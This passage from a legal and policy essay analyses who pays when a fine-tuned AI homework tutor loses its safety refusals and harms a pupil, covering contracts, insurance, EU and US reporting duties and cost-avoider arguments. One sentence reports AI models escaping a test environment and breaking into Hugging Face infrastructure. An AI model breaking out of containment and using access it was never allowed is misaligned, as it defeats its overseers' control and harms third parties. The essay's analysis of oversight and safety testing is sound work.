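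OpenAI's condition is easier to meet but also easier to overlook. Its agreement requires consent from a parent or guardian and does not mention schools. A school's consent may therefore satisfy US privacy law but not the contract. If the tutoring company had relied on the school's permission, OpenAI could argue that the company had broken the agreement, which would give OpenAI a second ground to claim an indemnity.

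Thinking Machines Lab restricts the training data. Customers may not upload information that they know, or should know, comes from or is about children under 13, or under the local age limit for online services if that is higher. They also may not upload health information. Dialogues written by the company's own teachers would be allowed. A real chat in which a 12-year-old asks about dieting would break both rules, although such chats would be especially useful for teaching a tutor to respond safely.

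These conditions do not protect the supplier from a claim by the pupil. They may help it argue that it never expected children to use the model, but that argument is weak if the supplier knew what the customer was building.

### Two open-weight licences

The tutoring company's 8-billion-parameter model could have come with a licence such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, dated 23 July 2024. Under that licence, Meta gives no warranties and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses, and the company must indemnify Meta against third-party claims related to the company's use of the model. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids using the model to promote self-harm, including eating disorders. It also requires companies to tell users about known dangers of their AI systems, though a company that never tested its tutor may not know of any.

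Alibaba releases Qwen3 under the Apache License 2.0, which dates from January 2004. The licence has no policy on acceptable uses, and it excludes the contributors' liability for direct and indirect losses as far as the law allows. It does not require a general indemnity. But if the tutoring company offers schools a warranty, the company does so on its own behalf and must protect the model's contributors from any liability that the warranty creates for them.

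Neither licence bans products for children or requires a new safety test after fine-tuning. A company that trains a Llama model on a host's servers may also have to indemnify both the host and Meta for the same injury.

### Does the customer have to pay for the host's carelessness?

If a jury found the host 30% at fault because it never checked the tuned model, the indemnities, read literally, would let the host recover even that share of the damages from the tutoring company, because the claim relates to the customer's fine-tuning or application.

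In the United States, the tutoring company has a good argument that it shouldn't have to pay for the supplier's negligence. Courts in many states won't make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it, and neither OpenAI's clause nor Thinking Machines Lab's mentions the supplier's own negligence. A host would answer that the wording is broad, both sides are businesses and the price reflected the risk. The outcome would depend on which state's law governs the contract.

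Both companies' terms require arbitration for disputes with customers, and Thinking Machines Lab's terms make it confidential, so the public may never learn how such disputes end. The family did not agree to arbitrate, so its lawsuit would normally stay in open court. A jury and an arbitrator could therefore reach different conclusions about who caused the same injury.

Some buyers get better terms. OpenAI dropped the customer's promise to indemnify it from the agreement that the US government approved for federal buyers on 30 April 2026, and the liability cap in that agreement does not apply to personal injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. Bargaining power was not the only reason for dropping the indemnity, since US agencies are generally not allowed to promise open-ended indemnities. But the agreement does show that a supplier can accept an exception for injuries and still do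 business.

### What each side should ask for

The law firm Orrick suggests contract terms for base developers worried about the AI Act. Licensees would report fine-tuning promptly, let the developer audit them, supply the documentation it needs, and pay for updating its regulatory disclosures. The developer could also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning it allows, and state that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. The proposed indemnity covers regulatory fines that the developer incurs because the modifier broke the contract. It does not cover damages owed to an injured child, so a developer that wanted that protection would need another clause.

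These terms are harder to attach to open weights. A model qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions only if people may freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission allows reasonable safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but Orrick notes that the Commission has not defined which terms qualify. A ban on deliberately removing refusals seems likely to qualify, but a requirement to get the developer's approval for every fine-tuning run probably would not.

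The app company should ask for things in return, starting with those that cost the supplier little:

| Request | Why the tutoring company needs it |
|---|---|
| Test results for the base model, by subject | To see whether it refuses questions about starvation before any tuning |
| Results from typical fine-tuning runs, and the settings used | To estimate how much safety behaviour its own training may remove |
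| The tuned model's scores, not only a pass or fail | To see how close the model came to failing |
| Safety examples to mix into the training data | To avoid having to write thousands of its own |
| Notice before the model, the filters or the safety checks change | To repeat its tests before pupils use the new version |
| Preservation of the weights and logs after an injury | To find out whether fine-tuning caused the answer |
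| An exception to the cap for bodily injury | To recover the supplier's share of a large judgment |

The request to preserve weights has become urgent for some of OpenAI's customers. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions will stop on the same day. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's published minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require shorter notice. After the shutdown, the family could test the tuned model only if OpenAI kept it running, which OpenAI says may be possible in some cases on dedicated capacity.

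Microsoft has offered longer support for the same models. It extended training for current customers, and had already promised to keep tuned models running after their base models retire (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog).

A small company can seldom change a large supplier's terms. It may do better to choose a supplier that already publishes useful test results. It should also be careful about what it promises schools. If it guarantees that the tutor is safe but its supplier guarantees nothing, the company alone has to pay if the tutor proves unsafe.

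### A $2 million judgment

Suppose the pupil's injuries are permanent and a US jury awards $2 million. It finds the app company 70% at fault and the base developer, which also hosted the fine-tuning, 30%. The app company has $300,000 in assets, no other debts, and a liability policy that would pay up to $1 million unless an exclusion for AI applies. Its contract with the base developer caps liability at the fees it paid over the previous year, which were $12,000.

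How much the pupil collects depends on the insurance policy and on how the state treats shared fault. With *several* liability, each company owes only its own share, here $1.4 million and $600,000. With *joint* liability, each owes the full amount until the pupil has been paid. In negligence cases, California makes liability joint for economic losses such as medical bills, but several for pain and suffering. The table assumes that $800,000 of the award is for economic losses, and that the family can put the app company's money towards that company's share for pain and suffering first.

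| Who is liable, and how | Does the policy pay? | App company and insurer pay | Base developer pays | Pupil never receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, severally | Yes | $1,300,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Both, severally | No | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Both, under California's rule | Yes | $1,300,000 | $700,000 | Nothing |
| Both, under California's rule | No | $300,000 | $1,160,000 | $540,000 |
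| Both, jointly | Yes | $1,300,000 | $700,000 | Nothing |
| Both, jointly | No | $300,000 | $1,700,000 | Nothing |
| App company only | Yes | $1,300,000 | Nothing | $700,000 |
| App company only | No | $300,000 | Nothing | $1,700,000 |

The $12,000 cap is not in the table because it does not limit what the base developer owes the pupil. A court would hurt the pupil's prospects far more if it released the base developer from liability, perhaps because it thought the fine-tuning broke the causal link. In the last row, the pupil wins the case but collects only 15% of the award.

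Real insolvencies usually leave the claimant with less. If the app company also owed $700,000 to other unsecured creditors, such as its landlord and cloud provider, the pupil and those creditors would share the $300,000 in proportion to what each was owed. With several liability, the pupil's claim of $1.4 million would be two-thirds of the total debt, so the pupil would receive $200,000. A bank with security over the company's assets would be paid before any of them. The shareholders would normally owe nothing.

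An indemnity from a company in this position is worth very little. When the policy does not pay and liability is joint, the base developer pays $1.1 million more than its share. It has a good claim to recover the excess, but the company that owes it has no money left. Under US bankruptcy law, a company that shares a debt with a bankrupt company generally cannot recover from it until the victim has been paid in full, so the developer's claim should not reduce the pupil's share of what remains.

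### When the app company pays first

*Recourse* works in the other direction if the app company has money. Suppose a large publisher owned the tutor, and the family collected the full $2 million from the publisher under joint liability. The publisher would normally have a right of *contribution*, which would let it recover the $600,000 it paid beyond its share from the others at fault.

The base developer would first cite the cap and offer $12,000. OpenAI's and Thinking Machines Lab's caps cover liability under the agreement. The publisher could reasonably argue that contribution falls outside the agreement because it is a right under the general law, but that reading is not certain.

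The developer's better argument is the indemnity. If the publisher promised to cover the developer's losses from claims about the tutor, it would have to refund any contribution the developer paid. The publisher could recover $600,000, $12,000 or nothing, depending on how a tribunal interpreted two clauses. An insurer that paid the claim and took over the publisher's right to recover would be bound by the same clauses.

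Many cases will settle before a court has to decide who finally pays, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did. In many states, the other defendants can't bring contribution claims against one that settles in good faith, although an express indemnity may still be enforceable. The base developer could therefore settle early for $200,000 and leave the app company to face the rest of the claim. A court usually has to approve a child's settlement, so the judge can ask whether the remaining defendant is able to pay.

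### The EU rule for small software suppliers

In the EU, a company that has compensated the family under the new product liability directive can recover money from others liable for the same damage, and national law decides how they share the cost. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product can waive this right by contract with the software maker for defects in that software. The software maker must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which broadly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting linked companies.

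Most well-known base developers are much too large to qualify. The tutoring company might qualify, but the rule does not help it as the maker of the finished tutor. The rule would help if the company sold its tuned model to a textbook publisher that built its own app and waived its right to recover compensation from the company. The publisher would then have to compensate an injured pupil and could not recover the money from the tutoring company. The waiver would not reduce the pupil's claim against either of them.

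It is less clear whether a large developer can rely on a similar waiver. One could argue that it cannot, because an exception for small companies would be pointless if every company could do the same. But the directive leaves recourse largely to national law, and some countries give businesses wide freedom to divide losses by contract. Others, including Germany, restrict unfair standard terms even between businesses. Until courts rule on this, a small app company cannot be sure whether a large developer's waiver is valid.

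### Will the insurance pay?

A US business usually has *general liability* insurance, which covers bodily injury to other people. A software company may also buy *errors and omissions* insurance for mistakes in its professional work, but those policies often exclude bodily injury. If the general liability policy excludes AI, the tutoring company could have both policies and still not be covered for the pupil's hospital stay.

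That exclusion is now easy for insurers to add. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury as well as for harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, so the policy would still cover the pupil's injury. Because the exclusions are optional, two tutoring companies with the same kind of policy may have quite different protection.

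The broader exclusion applies to injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many US courts interpret broadly. The tutoring company could argue that the injury arose from a human mistake, its failure to test. I doubt this would often succeed, since the pupil followed a plan that the AI wrote. But courts interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the exact wording still matters.

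Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that pays when an AI system performs below the level expected from an initial assessment. The policy could suit a company whose next round of fine-tuning weakens its tutor's refusals, provided that the assessment measured refusals. If the assessment covered only maths and biology answers, a tutor that taught well but gave out starvation plans might not count as performing worse.

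Even a policy that covers AI can pay the victim less than its limit. In some policies, legal defence costs count towards the limit, so a $400,000 defence would leave $600,000 of the $1 million for the pupil. If the company falsely told the insurer that it tested every release, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy. Timing is a particular problem when the victim is a child. A *claims-made* policy covers claims that arrive while it is in force, so it may not cover a pupil who is injured at 14 and sues at 20. An *occurrence* policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, even if the claim comes years later.

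Before buying an AI tutor, schools can require the seller to carry insurance, which reduces the risk that it will be unable to pay a court judgment. The usual one-page certificate seldom lists every exclusion, so schools should ask for the policy's exclusions and for the insurer's written confirmation that the policy covers bodily injury caused by the tutor's answers.

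## Who must tell whom that safety may be lost

Insurance helps only after an injury, whereas an early warning might have kept the pupil out of hospital. The tutoring company skipped the test because it assumed that a model trained to refuse would keep refusing. In their policy brief, Henderson and colleagues recommended telling customers that "base model safety guardrails may not be preserved after fine-tuning". They argued that customers who don't know this may release unsafe products and face "downstream liability".

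That recommendation covers only one direction. Schools and parents also need to know when a tutor has become unsafe, and a base developer cannot fix a fault that nobody reports to it. A *notification duty* is an obligation to tell a named party about a risk, a change or an incident within a set time. The law already contains several such duties, but most don't cover a basic homework tutor because they apply to very large models or to systems that grade and select pupils.

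### What the base developer owes the app company

The oldest basis in the United States is the common-law duty to warn. Under section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a supplier must take reasonable care to warn users if it knows, or has reason to know, that its product is likely to be dangerous in its expected use, and has no reason to believe that users will realise this. Base developers have known about the danger since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI their results, and many developers invite customers to fine-tune. The main dispute would be over whether the tutoring company should already have known about the danger.

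A supplier can often leave it to an expert buyer to warn end users, but courts ask whether the buyer's expertise covered the danger in question. In the asbestos case *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to end users by adequately warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that knows or should know of the specific danger. Either way, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to protect those users. The court let a verdict against the supplier stand, even though the buyer, Johns-Manville, knew a great deal about asbestos.

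A ten-person tutoring company may write excellent software without knowing that fine-tuning a model on photosynthesis lessons can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The expert-buyer defence is therefore weak for a developer with many small customers, but much stronger when the customer is a large publisher with its own machine-learning researchers. A warning also costs almost nothing, so a developer would struggle to justify omitting it. The family still has to show that a warning would have changed what the tutoring company did. Courts in many states presume that a buyer would have followed an adequate warning, but elsewhere the family would need evidence, such as emails showing that the company acted on other safety advice.

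The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, this depends on whether the seller can identify the customers at risk, whether they are probably unaware of the danger, whether a warning would reach them, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. If a host later discovers that tuned versions of one model often fail on questions about eating, it should probably write to its customers, since it has all their addresses. A publisher of open weights may only be able to post a notice.

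EU law is more specific about the documents a provider must supply than about the risk that fine-tuning removes safety behaviour. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that plan to build on it enough information for a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. According to the European Commission, this documentation includes intended tasks and acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements, and information about the training and testing data. The provider must supply it without waiting for a request and keep it up to date.

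That list does not mention whether the model's refusals survive fine-tuning, so a developer could complete every item without addressing it. Fragile refusals could reasonably count as one of the model's "limitations", since a customer who does not know about them hardly has a good understanding of the model.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds a 14-day deadline for signatories to answer downstream companies' requests for the information needed to understand a model, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. Signatories also fill in a standard *Model Documentation Form*, which marks the items they must give downstream companies without being asked. They must publish contact details for requests (DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models*). The tutoring company could therefore ask a signatory how much safety behaviour the model loses in typical fine-tuning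 runs.

The tutoring company would have to know that there was something to ask about. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, distinguishes information that a supplier *pushes* to its customers from information that customers *pull* by asking. He considers pushing better when the recipient may not know that the information exists or matters, as with the tutoring company.

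### The exemption for open models

A company that starts from open weights may not be entitled even to the standard documents. According to the European Commission, the provider of a model that does not pose systemic risk is exempt from the duty to inform downstream companies if it releases the model without charge under a truly free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The base model in the tutoring case is far below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its publisher would probably be exempt if it used a suitable licence.

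The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models already provide transparency. This is true of the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but the argument is less convincing for refusals, because nobody can tell from the weights how much of the refusal behaviour will remain after fine-tuning on 50 million tokens of tutoring data. Finding out requires fine-tuning the model and testing it, which the publisher could do once for thousands of users. Even a publisher that does not qualify for the exemption has until 2 August 2027 to comply if it put the model on the market before August 2025.

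If the tutor marked exams, Article 25(4) would require a written agreement on sharing information, and the European Commission's current text makes no exception for open-source general-purpose models. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company whose tutor grades pupils could therefore ask an open-weight publisher for help that a company with a homework tutor could not demand.

Schnurr would limit this duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. Each supplier would collect information from its own suppliers and pass it down the chain. His reason is that nobody can sign an agreement with a company they cannot identify. But an open-weight publisher seldom has a contract about any particular tutor, so the proposal might exempt many publishers that the Act deliberately covers. It would also suit large suppliers. Microsoft is among the CERRE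 members that gave the paper's series support or input, although CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the contents.

He also suggests that the more an input shapes a system's risks, the more information its supplier should have to provide. This would help the tutoring company, which could ask for a great deal about its base model because the model writes every word the company's pupils read.

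### What suppliers tell customers now

Current warnings are mostly general advice to test. In its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta advises developers to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications of the model". OpenAI also tells customers, in its fine-tuning guide, to run their own evaluations. Both are good advice, but a busy engineer could read either as a reminder to check that the product works.

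The sentence Henderson and colleagues propose is better because it gives the reason for testing. A tutoring company that reads it learns that the base model's published safety results may no longer apply to its own version. The company still doesn't learn which questions to ask or how many failures are too many. No supplier can honestly promise that a particular method will preserve the refusals, since Henderson and colleagues found no foolproof mitigation.

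### What the app company owes the base developer

If the company tests its tutor and finds that it produces starvation plans, the AI Act does not oblige the company to tell the base developer, as Orrick points out. Yet the Commission's template for training summaries and the Code's documentation form both call for information about fine-tuned versions, and signatories of the Code promise to update their documents when relevant facts change. Customers have that information, and they don't have to report it to the developer unless a contract requires it.

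The common law does not help much either, because a buyer normally owes a duty of care to the people its product might injure, not to its supplier. A supplier that cannot see its customers' tuned models, as on Amazon's cloud, may therefore never find out that tuning has removed a model's safety behaviour.

This is a loss because one company's results are hard to interpret alone. If 500 companies fine-tune the same model, each asks its version 60 questions about eating, and every version fails 1% of the time, about 45% of the companies will see at least one failure. Most of those will see only one, which looks like bad luck. Together, the companies will record about 300 failures in 30,000 questions. The base developer could look for a pattern in those failures, such as a common learning rate, and warn everybody.

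For this reporting to work, companies have to give the number of test questions as well as the number of failures, and include tests that found no failures. A useful report would also give the base model's version, the kind of training data, the main settings, and the results before and after tuning. It need not include the dialogues or any pupil's chat. Thirty days would be soon enough to report a test result to the developer, but companies should report an injury, or a dangerous answer that has already reached a child, within a day.

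Schnurr also wants information to flow upstream, including news of incidents in other systems that use the same input. He warns that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most. This is plausible, because by then each company's lawyers will regard the other company as a likely defendant.

### What schools and parents should hear

The app company knows which schools bought the tutor and usually which pupils had the dangerous chats, so it can easily find the people to warn. If the tutor were high-risk and the company, as its provider, had reason to think it broke the AI Act's rules, Article 20 would require the company to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform the schools as deployers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A school with reason to believe that the high-risk tutor presented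 a risk would have to inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

Neither rule mentions parents. The rules also don't cover the basic homework tutor, so the company has to look to general law. In the United States, the duty to warn after a sale probably applies, since the company can easily reach its customers by email. In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but a pupil who knows this could still follow the diet.

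A good message to parents would give the dates when the tutor was unsafe, the subject of the bad answers, what the company has done and whom to call if a child has been eating very little, without repeating the technical warning. The company should send it on the day it switches the tutor off. If the logs show that only three pupils received starvation plans, the company would do better to phone the safeguarding leads at their schools than to send 20,000 families a letter that might give other children the idea of starving themselves.

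A permanent on-screen notice that the tutor "may give unsafe advice" would be a poor substitute for fixing the tutor. According to the commentary to the *Restatement (Third)*, a warning does not excuse a seller that could reasonably have made the design safer.

### Reporting to an authority

After the injury, six sets of rules might require someone to tell a public body. They differ mostly in what starts the clock.

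| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Time limit | Does it reach the homework tutor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident | 15 days, with shorter limits for some incidents | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | No, the base model is too small |
| EU market surveillance regulation | Provider of any AI system, on Schnurr's reading | Reason to believe that the system presents a risk | No fixed number of days | Probably |
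| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer, among others | A dangerous product, or an accident with serious effects on health | Immediately for a dangerous product; without undue delay for an accident | Disputed |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | Information pointing to a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or to an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours | Probably not |
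| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Developer of a high-risk system | Discovery of algorithmic discrimination | 90 days | No, it concerns a different harm |

Article 73 is the most detailed of these. Under the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, a serious incident is one that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists death and serious damage to health among them, so a hospital stay caused by a tutor's diet plan would probably qualify. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days normally, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

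The article's 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the period can start when a school learns of a fault in the AI tutor that marks its exams, a headteacher who waits a fortnight before telling the provider could leave it one day to report. The provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the cause. An engineer who retrains the tutor first, even with good intentions, could breach that rule. Saving a copy of the weights and switching the tutor off would be safer.

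The 2026 amendments postponed only part of the Act, the first three sections of Chapter III (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it was not itself postponed. But the delayed sections contain the rules on which systems are high-risk, and until they apply, Article 73 has no systems to cover. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives 2 December 2027 as the date for education systems, and still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

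Most reports under Article 73 will go to a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that if one company made both the model and the tutor, the EU's AI Office supervises the system and receives the report. A base developer that sells its own tutor would therefore report to the AI Office, while its customers would report to authorities in up to 27 countries. Those authorities have to pass serious incidents on to the Commission, so someone at the Commission could in principle notice that five different tutors are built on the same model.

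Article 55 is a separate rule that applies only to the largest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

The best legal basis for a report about the homework tutor is the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Schnurr notes that it applies to every AI system within the AI Act's scope, high-risk or not, and obliges providers to inform authorities if they have reason to believe a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. On his reading, the tutoring company already had this duty in December 2026. A bad test result could trigger it before any child was hurt. However, the rule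 has no fixed deadline or dedicated form, and a small company could easily be unaware of it.

### What product-safety law does better

The US Consumer Product Safety Act has the most useful trigger for a duty to report. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, even without an injury or proof that its product caused one. If the information is unclear, the regulator normally allows up to ten working days to investigate first. Manufacturers, importers and retailers all have this duty, unless they know that the regulator already has adequate information. A similar rule for AI would cover the host, the app company and a reseller.

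The Act defines a consumer product as an article, or a component of one, for use in places such as homes and schools. The word "article" fits a talking teddy bear much better than an app that runs in a browser. Even for the bear, it is untested whether dangerous conversation counts as a product defect.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use. Regulators must consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they assess its safety. The AI Act's recitals call the regulation a safety net for AI systems that are related to products and are not high-risk. Lawyers can still argue about whether an app without a device is an item, or is "related to" a product. If the regulation applies, the company must also warn consumers directly, including the parents.

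Colorado's 2024 law required developers of AI used in important decisions, such as school admissions, to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably caused discrimination. The state delayed the law to June 2026 and then took up a replacement, so the original text is more useful for drafting new rules than for determining current duties. Its best feature is that a single discovery requires the developer to notify both the regulator and its customers. However, 90 days would be far too long to wait if an AI tutor were giving students starvation plans.

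### A notice for the tutoring case

The base developer or host could send the following notice with the model, and again whenever a fine-tuning job finishes:

> Fine-tuning can weaken this model's refusals of dangerous requests, even if your training data is harmless. Our published safety results apply only to the original model. Before release, list every subject on which a bad answer could injure your users. If children will use your product, include eating, self-harm and contact with strangers. On each subject, put at least 300 different questions to both the original model and your version, using the same instructions, settings and filters as your product. Ask someone qualified in the subject to review the answers. Release your version only if it gives no dangerous answer. Otherwise, repair it and test it again with new questions. Repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning and every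 change of model or filter. If your product gives a user a dangerous answer, switch that version off, keep its weights, settings and logs, and contact our safety desk within 24 hours at the number below. Do not send us the user's name. We will reply within two working days and will warn other customers if they may have the same fault.

The pass mark is strict so that a version failing on 1% of risky questions would seldom pass. But even a much better version, one that fails on 1 in 1,000, would pass on a single subject 74% of the time and on all five subjects in the earlier test plan only 22% of the time. The company would often have to repair and retest a fairly good tutor, and a base developer might reasonably allow one failure in a larger sample. A strict pass mark still seems right for a product that 14-year-olds use alone in the evening.

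In the last paragraph of the notice, the developer also commits to replying to customers' reports and warning others. Without that commitment, customers would have little reason to report anything.

### Would the notices work?

People ignore warnings, and a paragraph on page nine of a model card would probably do nothing. But the reader here is a business, and the supplier can choose when to show the warning. A host could display it when training finishes, with the model's scores from before and after. A notice such as "Your version gave 32 dangerous answers to 100 questions; the original gave five" is hard to ignore. A host could also ask the customer to enter its test results before the new model goes live.

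A more serious worry is that notices would shift blame to the company that may be least able to pay. Once the base developer has warned the tutoring company, a jury will probably assign the tutoring company more of the fault. In the earlier example of a $2 million judgment, the pupil collected only 15% of the award when the app company alone was liable and its insurer refused to pay. A warning could therefore leave a family worse off. Courts and legislators can avoid this by treating a notice as one precaution among several. A host that could have tested the tuned model cheaply has not taken every reasonable precaution if it only told a ten-person company to run the tests.

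Companies may also decide it is safer not to know, since each report is evidence that someone knew of the danger. The law can reduce this fear without hiding the facts from the family. A company that reports under the Consumer Product Safety Act may still deny that its product is defective, and under the US federal rules of evidence a plaintiff generally cannot use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. Protection is stronger in aviation, where US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Schnurr suggests that AI companies could build a shared incident database modelled on those in aviation or cybersecurity. Any such protection should cover only the report and leave the chat logs, test results and weights available as evidence, or a company could shield its most damaging documents by reporting them.

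Protection alone will not persuade everyone to report faults, so there must also be a penalty for failing to report them. At present, a company that finds a fault in its AI homework tutor and does not report it may face no penalty unless someone is hurt.

Open weights are the hardest case, because the publisher does not know who has them. Meta has asked people for contact details before they download its Llama models from Hugging Face, which helps it reach those people but not anyone who gets a copy from them. A publisher can put the notice in the model card and the licence, and have its training software print the warning at the end of every run. It can also post dated advisories that anyone may subscribe to, as software makers do for security flaws. These steps would not reach someone who wants the refusals gone, but that person does not need the warning. The tutoring company is honest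 and would probably read a message in the training software it uses.

### Notice alone or a required test

A notice prevents harm only if the recipient acts on it. Suppose 100 small companies fine-tune models for children, and 20 of the models lose many of their refusals. If 40 companies run a good test because of a notice, and their models are as likely to be faulty as the others, they will find about eight of the 20 faulty models. If the law requires the test and 90 companies comply, they will find about 18. These numbers are invented, but a notice would have to lead an unusually large share of companies to test in order to match a rule that most companies obey.

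At $15,000 a test, testing costs $600,000 under the notice and $1.35 million under the requirement, or $75,000 per faulty model either way. That is less than the $105,000 of yearly harm in the earlier negligence example, where the loss of refusals was large. Companies that ignore a notice probably also tune carelessly, so the extra tests under the requirement would find more faults than this calculation assumes. The $1,500 screening test is enough to detect a large loss, and using it lowers the cost to $7,500 per faulty model.

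The main argument for relying on notice is that it is quick to introduce and hard to get badly wrong. Somebody has to define a required test, and a company under pressure could comply by asking the model 300 easy questions. Regulators could counter this by keeping some questions secret and changing them often, but that takes staff and money. A fixed test also becomes less useful over time, because pupils' slang changes and companies learn what the test covers.

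The other notices would still be needed even with a good test, because a tutor that passes may still fail occasionally. With hundreds of pupils asking about food each year, a child may be the first to discover the fault. Whether the next school hears about it then depends on someone having a duty to report it.

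## Whether the law should bind the base developer, the app company or both

A law that requires a safety test, or makes a company pay when nobody ran one, has to specify which company it binds. Economists who study accident law usually recommend choosing whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. They call this party the *cheapest cost avoider*.

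Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a rule for courts. Under Learned Hand's formula, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could have been expected to prevent. Under their test, the court decides only who was in the best position to make that comparison before the accident and act on it. That party then pays for the harm, whether or not it was careless. A judge would not need to know how much it costs to test a tutoring app's refusals properly.

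### Why there is no single cheapest preventer

For the tutor, each company can easily do something that the other cannot. The base developer knows how it trained the model's refusals, and a single study of which kinds of fine-tuning weaken them can serve thousands of customers. The app company knows its dialogues and pupils, and it controls the finished tutor's instructions and filters.

The split between base developer and app company is typical of general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer and the buyer of a single-purpose system often build it together, so both can foresee what might go wrong. A general-purpose model's developer is much further removed from the eventual harm, with more companies in between whose roles are often hard to tell apart.

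Some invented figures show what happens if the law binds only the base developer or only the app company. Suppose lost refusals cause $105,000 of harm a year in each app, as in the earlier negligence example. The base developer can halve this harm by spending $100,000 a year on a safer tuning procedure, which is $200 for each of its 500 customers. Each app company can cut the harm in its own app by 80% by spending $15,000 on testing and repair. If the two precautions work independently, together they cut the harm by 90%.

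| Who takes precautions | Cost per app | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Base developer | $200 | $52,500 | $52,700 |
| App company | $15,000 | $21,000 | $36,000 |
| Both | $15,200 | $10,500 | $25,700 |

Which party is "cheapest" to bind depends on the measure. The base developer prevents far more harm per dollar, but the total cost is lower if only the app company acts than if only the developer does. Binding both would lower the total by another $10,300 a year per app.

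*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it. It also says that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the layers of an AI system. This is slightly overstated, because the EU's product liability directive covers makers of components as well as finished products. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases.

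### Three options for regulating modified models

The most thorough comparison of the choices is *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They call the company that built a model the "upstream developer" and anyone else who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies it a "downstream developer". Writing mainly about the EU and the UK, they assume that governments will regulate upstream developers in any case, and consider what to do about the modifications.

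A government could regulate app companies directly by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified model, restore weakened safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous AI tutor without waiting for the base developer, and honest companies would know what the law required of them. From registration alone, the regulator would learn who is modifying models and for what purpose.

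Binding the app companies is difficult because there are so many of them. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing hub, many apparently modified versions of others. They also note that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules. Others would try to comply but lack the access or information to find out what their fine-tuning had damaged.

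Alternatively, the government could make base developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. They might have to test how their models behave after the changes customers are likely to make, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and cut off customers who weaken the safeguards, or leave a safety margin for the changes they expect. Many large developers already do some of this. The regulator would supervise a few well-resourced companies instead of thousands of small ones.

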